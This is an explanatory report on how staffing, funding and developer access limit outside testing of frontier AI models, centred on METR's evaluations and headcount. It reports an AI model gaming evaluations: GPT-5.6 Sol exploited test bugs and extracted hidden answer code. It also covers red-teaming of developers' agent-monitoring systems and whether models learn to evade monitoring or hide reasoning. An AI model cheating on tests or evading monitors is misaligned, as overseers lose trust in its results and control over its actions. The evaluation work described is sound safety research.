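# How staffing and funding limit outside testing of frontier AI models

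## What outside evaluators do and what access they are given

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, organizations that are neither the developer nor its customer test the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They run their own safety tests, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessment as a supplement that can help confirm a developer's safety claims and add independence and expertise. Only a few organizations do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research and SecureBio also test models before release, with SecureBio focusing on biological risks, and the British government has its own testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI).

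If a developer gave every evaluator unlimited access, the amount of extra testing would depend on evaluator capacity, which is the amount of testing an evaluator can complete in a period given its staff, money, computing and tools. An evaluator whose researchers are waiting for a model would do much more testing. One whose researchers have no free time for months would do about as much as it does now, though perhaps on more interesting material. The increase would also depend on the kind of testing and the kind of access.

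Outside evaluation began informally in August 2022, when OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, according to company documentation cited in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. By October 2026, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Throughout this period, outsiders saw unreleased models and internal records only with a developer's consent.

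### The kinds of work

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives an example from computer security. The evaluator sets the model up as an agent that can use tools over many steps, and the agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Software can score the attempt because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't.

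Other capability tests need more people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift study, evaluators compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. AISI found that red teaming takes more resources than automated testing, and that each scenario is usually tried only once. It also found human studies too slow to run for every danger of concern.

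Tests of behavior measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it looked for cheating, defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

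An evaluator can also review a developer's own risk report, and may do so without any new testing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers checked Anthropic's argument that its models were not making AI research dangerously fast. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

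Incident investigations are hard to schedule because nobody knows when something will go wrong. METR's *Updates* include written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September 2026 on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months earlier, METR had set out the questions that an outside investigation of an AI agent's misbehavior should answer and the access it might require.

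The broadest job is to assess a whole company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of misalignment, meaning AI agents that pursue ends their developers did not intend, in the agents that the companies use internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports company-wide assessment because risk arises from the way software, hardware and management practices interact, and because a model can do harm without ever being released to the public. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss risks elsewhere in the company.

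### The levels of access

Access means whatever a developer lets an evaluator use or see. At the lowest level, the evaluator has only the public model and needs no permission beyond the ordinary terms of use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen done without company involvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also used public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Such tests show what users can already get a model to do, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it, and they don't directly measure the capabilities of stronger models that the developer is using in-house. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments have only this level of access.

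At the next level of access, the evaluator can use the model before release through an API (a programming interface that lets the evaluator's software send requests), often with a limit on how quickly it can send requests. This allows pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing a model before the public has it, while the developer can still act on the findings. The results depend heavily on which version is tested. Developers save many checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model during training, and an early one may differ from the product. Safeguards also affect the results, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards.

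Some questions require even more access. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of models that a company plans to release for anyone to download. People who misuse such a model can retrain it, so evaluators need to be able to retrain it too.

The next level of access adds the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Evaluators can't tell from an answer alone whether the model made an honest mistake, found a shortcut or guessed that it was being tested. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and reported substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment. This evidence is less reliable if the developer penalizes bad thoughts in the chain of thought during training, because the model may learn to leave them out. METR counted it in OpenAI's favor that the company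 refrained from doing so.

Evaluators can learn things from non-public documents that they can't learn by prompting a model, such as what a company's own monitoring has caught. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used a version with five passages that were not in the public one, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues would also give evaluators access to training processes, records of how the company divides its computing, governance records and interviews with staff. Reviewing this material takes little computing, but it takes time from people who know enough to notice what is missing.

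Embedded evaluators have the deepest access. They work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can examine the safeguards as built and follow up leads immediately. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises. In the first, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results. METR argued in its GPT-5.6 Sol summary that ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading such monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

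Deeper access lets an evaluator take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels on roughly this basis. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. Even unlimited access would not be enough to reach those two levels, because the necessary methods have not been invented.

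### One evaluation from invitation to publication

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, shows where evaluators need each resource, starting with permission. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic to assess AI R&D, in particular whether the model would dramatically speed up the company's own research. Terms vary by case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues describe such contracts as custom and rarely public, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

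Testing a model takes staff time, and evaluators who are offered access sometimes decline. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, according to Anthropic's system card (the developer's document describing a model and the tests on it), as quoted by miclchen. It isn't clear from the public record whether more staff could have made up for the lack of time.

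Once an evaluator accepts a job, it has to decide who may know about it. METR (2026) reports that it sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer and which unreleased model they are working with, and they discuss the model by codename. This protects the developer, but it presumably also makes it harder to borrow a colleague when the work falls behind.

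The developer then opens the connection and usually supplies credits, which are prepaid use of the model and often free to the evaluator. Developers meter use in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent that works for hours on a programming task uses a great many. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. The developer under test therefore controls both the evaluator's access to the model and much of the computing used in the evaluation.

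The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date its results are due. METR had API access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. The window can be shorter than the gap between first access and release. For example, METR received a GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7.

METR used five tasks to test Opus 5.5. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning against a set of rated arguments. Evaluators can prepare tasks like these in advance, along with the human scores to compare against. To find out what a model is really capable of, they also try different prompts and build scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Thurnherr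 and colleagues observe that this work can be iterative and specific to each model, so some of the skilled work has to wait until evaluators get access to the model.

In an account from its early period, AISI reported that automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests with substantial manual work took one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming or human studies could take several weeks. Better tools may have shortened some of these times since. Based on AISI's figures, 10 business days would cover a round of automated testing with its report, or the manual tests with little time left to write them up.

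Running the tests is not the end of the staff work, because someone has to interpret the results. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure depended on what to do about the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
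| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | beyond 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. More credits would not obviously have helped, because the difficulty was in the tasks and how to score them.

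A developer may also have a redaction right, the power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. Sometimes the redactions matter little to the reader. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, of METR, listed the missing material as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, and wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

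Some agreements give developers more than a right to redact. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Under an informal understanding, they checked only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

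METR drafted a summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in the model's system card. Anthropic reported in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had described its evaluation as preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

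## How to tell whether staff or permission limits testing

In 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more dangerous. In a discussion of the new version on the web forum LessWrong, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic called third-party audit a "fabricated option", meaning one that people discuss as if it were available when it isn't. Hatfield-Dodds knew of no outside organization that could carry out a strong audit. Someone from METR replied that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained", but that developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck.

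If Hatfield-Dodds was right, a developer that offered more access would have got little extra testing until there were more people to do it, whereas if METR was right, testing would have increased fairly quickly.

### The disagreement in 2024

Hatfield-Dodds thought Anthropic was already doing what it could. Its revised policy committed it to seek outside experts' feedback on its capability and safeguard reports, and it had promised to fund new evaluators. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, had similarly said that the most urgent safety problem Anthropic couldn't directly address was the need for widely respected outside organizations that could judge such matters competently.

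Hatfield-Dodds also noted that METR disclaimed the role of auditor. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the disclaimer, which says that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude to have been audited by METR. METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped that governments, companies and other third parties would use the resulting methods. But METR also wrote that it had done its early work under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Another participant in the LessWrong thread pointed to those passages and argued that Anthropic could promise METR earlier and better access and let it publish.

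In its reply, METR conceded part of the staffing argument. It couldn't promise thorough evaluations to every leading developer at short notice, and it said this was understandably annoying for the companies. But it had written the disclaimer to stop people from assuming that it oversaw the developers and would raise the alarm if something went wrong. It also didn't want to discourage competitors by seeming to have the work covered already.

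METR's best argument was that some useful work needs little labor. An evaluator can comment on a draft safety policy or test protocol, go through a checklist of good practice with a developer, or place one employee inside the company to observe. When work like this doesn't happen, a shortage of staff is a poor explanation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a later example. Three people wrote it from a single internal document and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked for no redactions.

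Outside testing also takes work from the developer's staff. According to the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end". The post accepted that deep access might be hard to arrange but questioned why ordinary API access would be. One commenter compared sharing a model to clicking a button once the company has its systems set up, and thought the real difficulty was trusting an evaluator not to leak information or harm the company's reputation without good cause.

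METR seems to have been right about the light work. It's harder to say who was right about full evaluations, since METR agreed that it was short of capacity and neither side estimated how much more testing would have happened with extra access.

### One assessment

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to pin down:

**Share of an assessment completed = A × min(1, nT/D, C/K)**

A is the share of the assessment's questions that the evaluator's access allows it to answer. The evaluator assigns n people for a testing window of T working days. D is the number of person-days needed to work through the answerable questions, where a person-day is one day's work by one qualified person. C is the quantity of credits available, and K is the quantity the tests use. The "min" means the smallest of the three terms in the bracket, and the 1 is included because nobody can complete more than the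 whole assessment.

Suppose an assessment takes 120 person-days and the evaluator has four people, full access and ample credits. (Numbers here and in the rest of the section are made up unless a source is named.) The team has 10 working days, as METR did for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It can put in 40 person-days, so it completes a third of the assessment.

Doubling the testing window from 10 to 20 days raises the share of work completed from one third to two thirds, but only if the same four people stay. If two of them leave after 10 days to test another developer's model, the team puts in 60 person-days and completes half the work. If all four leave after 10 days, the team still completes only one third.

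Agent tests can be expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A developer can cover that expense with free credits but may still cap how quickly the evaluator can spend them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reach its cap. C should therefore count only the credits that evaluators can use within the window.

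Suppose the cap lets the team use 5% of the necessary credits each day, or half of them in 10 days. Staff time is still the binding constraint, the limit that currently holds output down, so easing another limit would change little. Adding four people would give the team enough staff time for two thirds of the assessment instead of one third, but the available credits would cover only half. Doubling the window instead would let the original four complete two thirds, because they would have more working time and more usable credits.

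### A year of assessments

The formula treats n as given, but an evaluator has to find those people. A hypothetical organization with 25 technical staff who each work 220 days a year would have 5,500 person-days a year. METR is about that size, with 27 technical staff listed on its website. If the organization spent half of its person-days on research and building tests, the remaining 2,750 would be enough for about 23 assessments at 120 person-days each.

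Now suppose developers release 30 models that year. The organization must skip seven or test some less thoroughly. It could cover all 30 by hiring eight more people on the same terms, or by cutting the labor per assessment to about 92 person-days.

No extension of the testing window changes the figure of 2,750. A longer window can still raise output if the staff have time to spare. The table assumes four people on every release, with the releases spread evenly over the year:

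| Testing window | Person-days that 30 releases would take up | Person-days available | Full assessments' worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 1,200 | 2,750 | 10 |
| 20 working days | 2,400 | 2,750 | 20 |
| 30 working days | 3,600 | 2,750 | about 23 |

With 10-day windows, this organization has 1,550 person-days left over. It can use most of them if developers double the windows. Once windows reach about 23 working days per release, it has no staff time left, and extending them further adds nothing on average.

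Releases don't arrive evenly, though, which is a separate reason to want longer windows. If three developers release models in the same two weeks, 12 evaluators can do only one full assessment's worth of work in 10 working days. With 30 working days they could finish all three, provided no other model arrives in the meantime. The extra time helps only if a quiet period follows the busy one, because otherwise the unfinished work accumulates.

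The size of each job matters at least as much as the number of jobs. METR's list of updates for 2026, up to early November, has two summaries of pre-deployment evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two attempts to defeat a developer's monitoring of its agents. Those two attempts lasted three weeks each. One person worked on the first and two on the second, so they took roughly 15 and 30 person-days, not counting preparation or writing afterwards. The imaginary organization could do about 90 exercises of the larger size in a year. If developers allowed only a handful, permission would clearly be the limit.

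A long placement inside a company uses far more labor. Anthropic has brought six METR employees into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the imaginary organization placed six employees at one developer full-time for a year, it would use 1,320 person-days, nearly half of the labor it has for assessments. That would leave enough for about 12 of the 120-day assessments at other developers.

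### How access changes the amount of labor

It would be convenient if deeper access simply raised A and left everything else alone. It can also change D, in either direction. In the next table, four people again have 10 working days and ample credits:

| Access | A | D (person-days) | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1/2 | 120 | 1/6 |
| Deeper, with the same total labor | 1 | 120 | 1/3 |
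| Deeper, with less guessing | 1 | 80 | 1/2 |
| Deeper, with twice as much labor | 1 | 240 | 1/6 |

D falls when the evaluator can look something up instead of inferring it. An evaluator who sees a model's reasoning may find out in minutes why it failed a task, while one who sees only its answers might run many more tests and still be unsure. An employee of the developer might be able to answer a question about the training data by sending one message.

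D rises when access brings a lot of new material, especially material that is hard to interpret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it found that much of the evidence later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to combine it. Interpreting such evidence takes staff time, and it isn't clear that a larger team would resolve the uncertainty.

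In the last row of the table, the evaluators complete no larger a share with deeper access than with limited access. The deeper access might still be worth having, because it lets them choose the most important questions from a longer list. But a developer that expected twice as much assessment would not get it.

If D stays the same, the share completed is proportional to access multiplied by staff, so it is zero if either is zero. Going from limited to full access doubles the share from one sixth to one third, and also doubling the team raises it to two thirds. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR placement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

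Whether staff or permission limits testing therefore depends on the kind of work. A few people may be enough to review a confidential risk report, so most of the difficulty is in getting the document. Testing a public model requires no special permission, so output depends on staff, computing and good tasks. A large human study before release needs both a developer willing to wait and people to run it. Hatfield-Dodds and METR, who disagreed in 2024, could both have been right if Hatfield-Dodds was thinking of a full audit and METR of a set of smaller jobs.

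Access might also substitute for some staff. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outsiders should get models as good as the ones developers' employees use, partly because outsiders could then direct large amounts of AI labor at safety work. An evaluator could presumably use that labor to write code, run tests and sort through transcripts, which would lower D.

AI agents would help less with deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, an evaluator with excellent AI agents would still need experienced people to choose the tests, and probably to judge what the results mean.

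### Signs of each limit

The clearest sign of a staff shortage is an evaluator turning down access that a developer has offered on reasonable terms. Unused credits and long delays between the end of testing and the report also suggest a shortage. In the 2024 exchange, the METR representative suggested a more direct sign, a public statement. If METR had a formal arrangement with a developer and missed an evaluation for lack of capacity, the two would probably want to say publicly that the developer had done its part and METR was at fault.

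Permission limits testing when a developer refuses evaluators' requests for a model, a document or an interview, or when evaluators have people and tests ready but spend the time on public models. It also limits testing when the window is too short for the staff already assigned. According to Axios, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short windows and limited API access were "downstream" of companies granting access voluntarily.

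Many cases are hard to attribute to staff or permission alone. For example, Apollo Research decided not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. To classify that decision, one would need to know how many staff Apollo had available and whether more staff would have made the work faster.

Some popular statistics don't help distinguish a shortage of staff from a lack of permission. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally, while the same few outside evaluators recurred across developers. One would expect this pattern whether hardly anyone else could do the work or developers let in only a few organizations they already trusted.

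The public record of developers' refusals is probably incomplete. Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side", which gives them a reason not to complain, and they may never make a request that they expect a developer to refuse. Outsiders would also rarely learn that METR had declined a job, because of the confidentiality rules in its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

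Developers' and evaluators' statements about what limits them also deserve some caution. A developer that blames a lack of qualified auditors faces fewer questions about its own secrecy, and an evaluator has reason to emphasize whichever shortage it wants others to relieve. The statements may still be true. METR's 2024 admission that it was short of capacity is fairly credible because it weakened METR's own case for more access.

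Changes in access offer better evidence. If a developer grants more access and evaluators quickly do more work in total, permission was limiting them, but if they do more at that developer and less everywhere else, they were short of staff. By October 2026, Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. So at least some organizations were willing to do the work once Anthropic invited them. This doesn't show what METR could have done with the same offer in 2024. If METR's work on other developers shrinks while six of its people are at Anthropic, that would suggest it is short of staff.

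The limit can also change as evaluators grow. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that fundraising constrained its recruiting to some degree. In August 2026 Barnes said that METR could raise the money but was limited by the supply of talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview.

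### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula's biggest simplification is to treat all qualified people as interchangeable. A biologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen may not be able to attack a monitoring system. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations go wrong, and financial independence from the company. These requirements reduce the number of people who can do any particular job. An organization with 2,750 person-days may have only a few hundred from people with the right skills, so it would be more accurate to apply the formula to each specialty separately.

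The formula also treats 12 people for 10 days as equal to four people for 30. If each person needs two days to learn the setup, the larger team has 96 useful person-days and the smaller one 112. The gap could be wider in practice, because evaluators often have to see one set of results before they know what to try next, and extra people can do little to speed that up. For this kind of work, a longer window is more useful than a shorter one with the same number of person-days.

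The formula omits the developer's own staff, who set up the connection, find documents and answer questions. They tend to be busiest just before a release. If an evaluator sends two dozen questions and the one engineer who knows the answers is busy fixing the product, adding evaluators or broadening permission won't speed up testing much.

Finally, the share of an assessment that testers complete doesn't measure how useful their work is. The first third may uncover the one serious flaw that matters. But if the aim is to show that a model can't do something dangerous, a third of the tests may support almost no conclusion, because the dangerous ability could lie in the untested part.

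## How many people can do the work

Only a handful of organizations test frontier models from outside, and several of them work with the same developers:

| Organization | Main subjects | Developers it has worked with include |
|---|---|---|
| METR (about 35 staff in August 2026) | Loss of control over AI agents; automation of AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive behavior | Anthropic, OpenAI |
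| Transluce | How models' behavior varies with circumstances | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Anthropic |
| Irregular | Computer security | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | AI agents that evade monitoring or human control | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Interpretability (how models work internally) | OpenAI |

The table has a headcount only for METR, so it doesn't show the size of the field. The British and US governments also have testing institutes, and the British one grew to more than 100 staff in 18 months, according to Longterm Wiki.

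Developers have begun asking for more of these organizations' time. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the first phase of a program described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic has three evaluators (METR, SecureBio and Accenture), so the two developers use six organizations in total, and METR works for both. If Google and Meta wanted similar arrangements, they would probably have to approach some of the same organizations.

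Counting organizations can also overstate how many people are available to test frontier models. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that promotes independent evaluation, has twelve members, but they include policy groups as well as testers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found the same names recurring across the members' boards and staff. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman's concern is independence, but the overlap also suggests that these organizations recruit from one small community.

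### METR's staff

METR had about 20 people when it advertised for a Head of People, in or before October 2024. It had grown to 35 by August 2026, according to 金融界's account of a Business Insider interview.

The number was higher by late November. The November 22 and 24 versions of METR's team page together name 34 people, 27 technical and seven in operations. The 34 do not include Barnes and Painter, who run METR, or Brian Goodrich and Nikola Jurkovic, whom Kinniment and colleagues list as contributors to METR's November update on AI capabilities. Adding these four gives at least 38 people, plus METR's policy staff.

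Some staff may also have left. Neev Parikh, whom Business Insider interviewed as a METR researcher in August, is on neither list. METR may therefore have had to recruit more people than its net growth in headcount.

METR has about 29 people who could work on evaluations, assuming Goodrich and Jurkovic are technical staff. Eleven people, including Barnes, contributed to the November update, which covered only public models. Six METR employees were working at Anthropic. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up more than half of the technical staff. The contributor list doesn't show how much time each person spent, and some may have spent only a few days. Still, METR would have trouble starting several more large projects at once.

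Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help in understanding or testing AI, 金融界 reported. Barnes said METR had far more work than it could cover, and Parikh said the shortage of people limited the questions it could study, especially about models' internal reasoning. Parikh wanted the whole field to be ten times larger.

### Pay

In 2026 METR advertised a job running evaluations at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) gives a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a job in cyberforensics, which involves reconstructing an attack from the digital traces it leaves.

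It is hard to tell from METR's advertisements how quickly its pay has risen, partly because the jobs differ. In May 2024 METR was already advertising a technical post at $209,000 to $555,000. In March 2026 the range for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, lower at both ends than the range for the evaluation job. The lowest salary on offer has risen with each of these advertisements, while the highest has moved much less.

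METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. Painter told Business Insider much the same, but added that METR can't offer equity, a share in a company's ownership. At a fast-growing AI company, equity could be worth more than the salary, so a researcher might take a large cut in total pay to join METR even if their salary stayed the same.

METR could try to make up for the missing equity with cash, but it would presumably have to pay existing staff more too, which gets expensive. As a made-up example, suppose it raised everyone's pay by $100,000 and this attracted five more people. The raise for the existing 35 would cost $3.5 million a year, or $700,000 per recruit on top of the recruit's own pay. An organization with plenty of money might reasonably decide not to do this, and would then say it was short of people.

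### Whether METR lacks money or people

Barnes at first partly blamed fundraising and later blamed the supply of talent, but this change was smaller than it appears. The earlier statement came from a fundraising appeal that already described growing the team as the "central constraint" on METR's research and its monitoring of the industry. Money mattered especially because AI companies were raising pay so fast. In August 2026, Barnes still wanted a team several times larger.

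METR was short of people on both occasions, but Barnes's view of whether more donations would fix the shortage had changed. METR's finances support the later view, since it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That would pay 35 people $503,000 each for about four years, before benefits, computing and other costs.

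METR was more positive about recruiting in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It credited "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for several hires, including researchers from top PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer. About two months later, Barnes described a shortage of talent.

Both accounts could be accurate. METR may get many applications from people who would be useful in a year or two and few from people who could lead an evaluation now. It probably also emphasized successful hiring in its progress report because the report was for donors. The headcount overstates the added labor, since several of the new full-time employees had already been working for METR as infrastructure contractors.

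Recruiting also takes time from the people who do the testing. METR's process can include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioral interviews, and a work trial of about two days at the office. If 20 candidates reached the trial and each took two days of a technical employee's time, the trials would use 40 person-days, a third of the 120 person-days assumed for an assessment earlier. If METR then hired six of them and colleagues spent 20 days training each, the training would use another 120 person-days.

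METR would recover the staff time it put into the six recruits fairly soon. If each recruit worked 220 days a year and spent half of that time on assessments, together they would add 660 person-days a year, enough for five and a half assessments. But METR would have to give up the staff time first, which is awkward when developers want several models tested in the same month. Recruiting can't relieve a shortage within a 10-day testing window.

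### Why few people qualify

METR wants a mix of skills that few jobs outside AI companies teach. Its evaluation staff need to manage projects, because they sometimes run many evaluations at once, and to communicate carefully with developers and regulators. The 2024 job advertisement listed cybersecurity, fraud and managing large groups of AI agents among its bonus skills. It also listed familiarity with AI labs' infrastructure and security constraints, which people mostly learn by working at a lab.

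Reviewing a developer's safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) requires similar knowledge. In the fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that these arguments were becoming more complex and more dependent on details of how developers had trained their models and built their safeguards. A good programmer from another industry could write tests, but might not notice that a developer had left out the most relevant result. METR therefore had to compete with developers for the same people.

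How many specialists an audit needs is less clear. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, would have the audit team match the development team role for role. Otherwise, Chiodo argues, nobody can audit the missing roles. The interview appears in an article by Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Chiodo's standard seems reasonable for a full audit of a company but too demanding for smaller jobs, some of which METR has done with one to three people. If every job needed a complete copy of the development team, METR could do almost nothing at its current size.

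The most pessimistic estimates of the talent supply concern proposals for regular, compulsory audits. Private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would carry these out under public rules. Irwin (2026) argues in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there are not enough people to staff a strict system of this kind, such as the one Massachusetts is considering, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

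Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or those about how companies govern themselves. Lawyers and accountants could presumably learn to do some of the governance work. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable. Their comments support the claim of a shortage, but neither Frazier nor Purser said how many people are available or needed.

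Location further limits how many people can do the work. METR expects technical staff to work from its office in Berkeley, California, three to five days a week, and strongly prefers in-person work even from people who need a visa, according to *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The office is close to the major AI companies, which makes it easier for METR and the companies to recruit each other's staff.

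Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people with the most relevant experience. Anthropic expects its evaluators not to hold equity in the company they evaluate. Someone who had just left Anthropic and kept their shares would not meet this expectation, despite knowing its systems better than almost anyone else outside the company.

Stricter independence rules would exclude more people. METR contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) faults AEF-1's employment check for missing recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. These seem like real gaps, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to be gentle with it, even without a current contract.

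Closing the gaps would make some evaluations harder to staff. If the forum required a year's wait, a researcher who left Anthropic in August 2026 couldn't evaluate the company until August 2027, but could still evaluate OpenAI's models. The loss would be smallest for an evaluator with recruits from several developers and enough projects to reassign them. It would be greater for a team of five, or for a specialty in which nearly everyone had worked for the same company.

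Evaluators also need staff to protect what developers share with them, and deeper access gives them more to protect. Ottenheimer wrote that METR advertised the cyberforensics post in the same week that it disclosed the theft of an API key, which went unnoticed for three weeks, and a software flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data. Security staff are expensive, and the time they spend on this work isn't spent testing models.

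Painter is more optimistic than Irwin about how quickly the field could grow. Painter told Business Insider that with either clear regulation or shared industry norms, the field could expand very fast and more employees of AI companies might be willing to join METR. More than a thousand employees of frontier labs have signed an open letter warning about the speed of AI development, according to 金融界. If 2% of a thousand signers moved to outside evaluators, those 20 people would equal more than half of METR's staff in August.

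Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs, and many of the signers may not have the right skills. But the example helps explain how Painter and Frazier could both be right. Very few qualified people may be free to join an evaluator today, while the developers employ many more who could do the work. In that case, the number evaluators could hire depends partly on what would persuade those people to leave.

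### Who moved to METR in 2026

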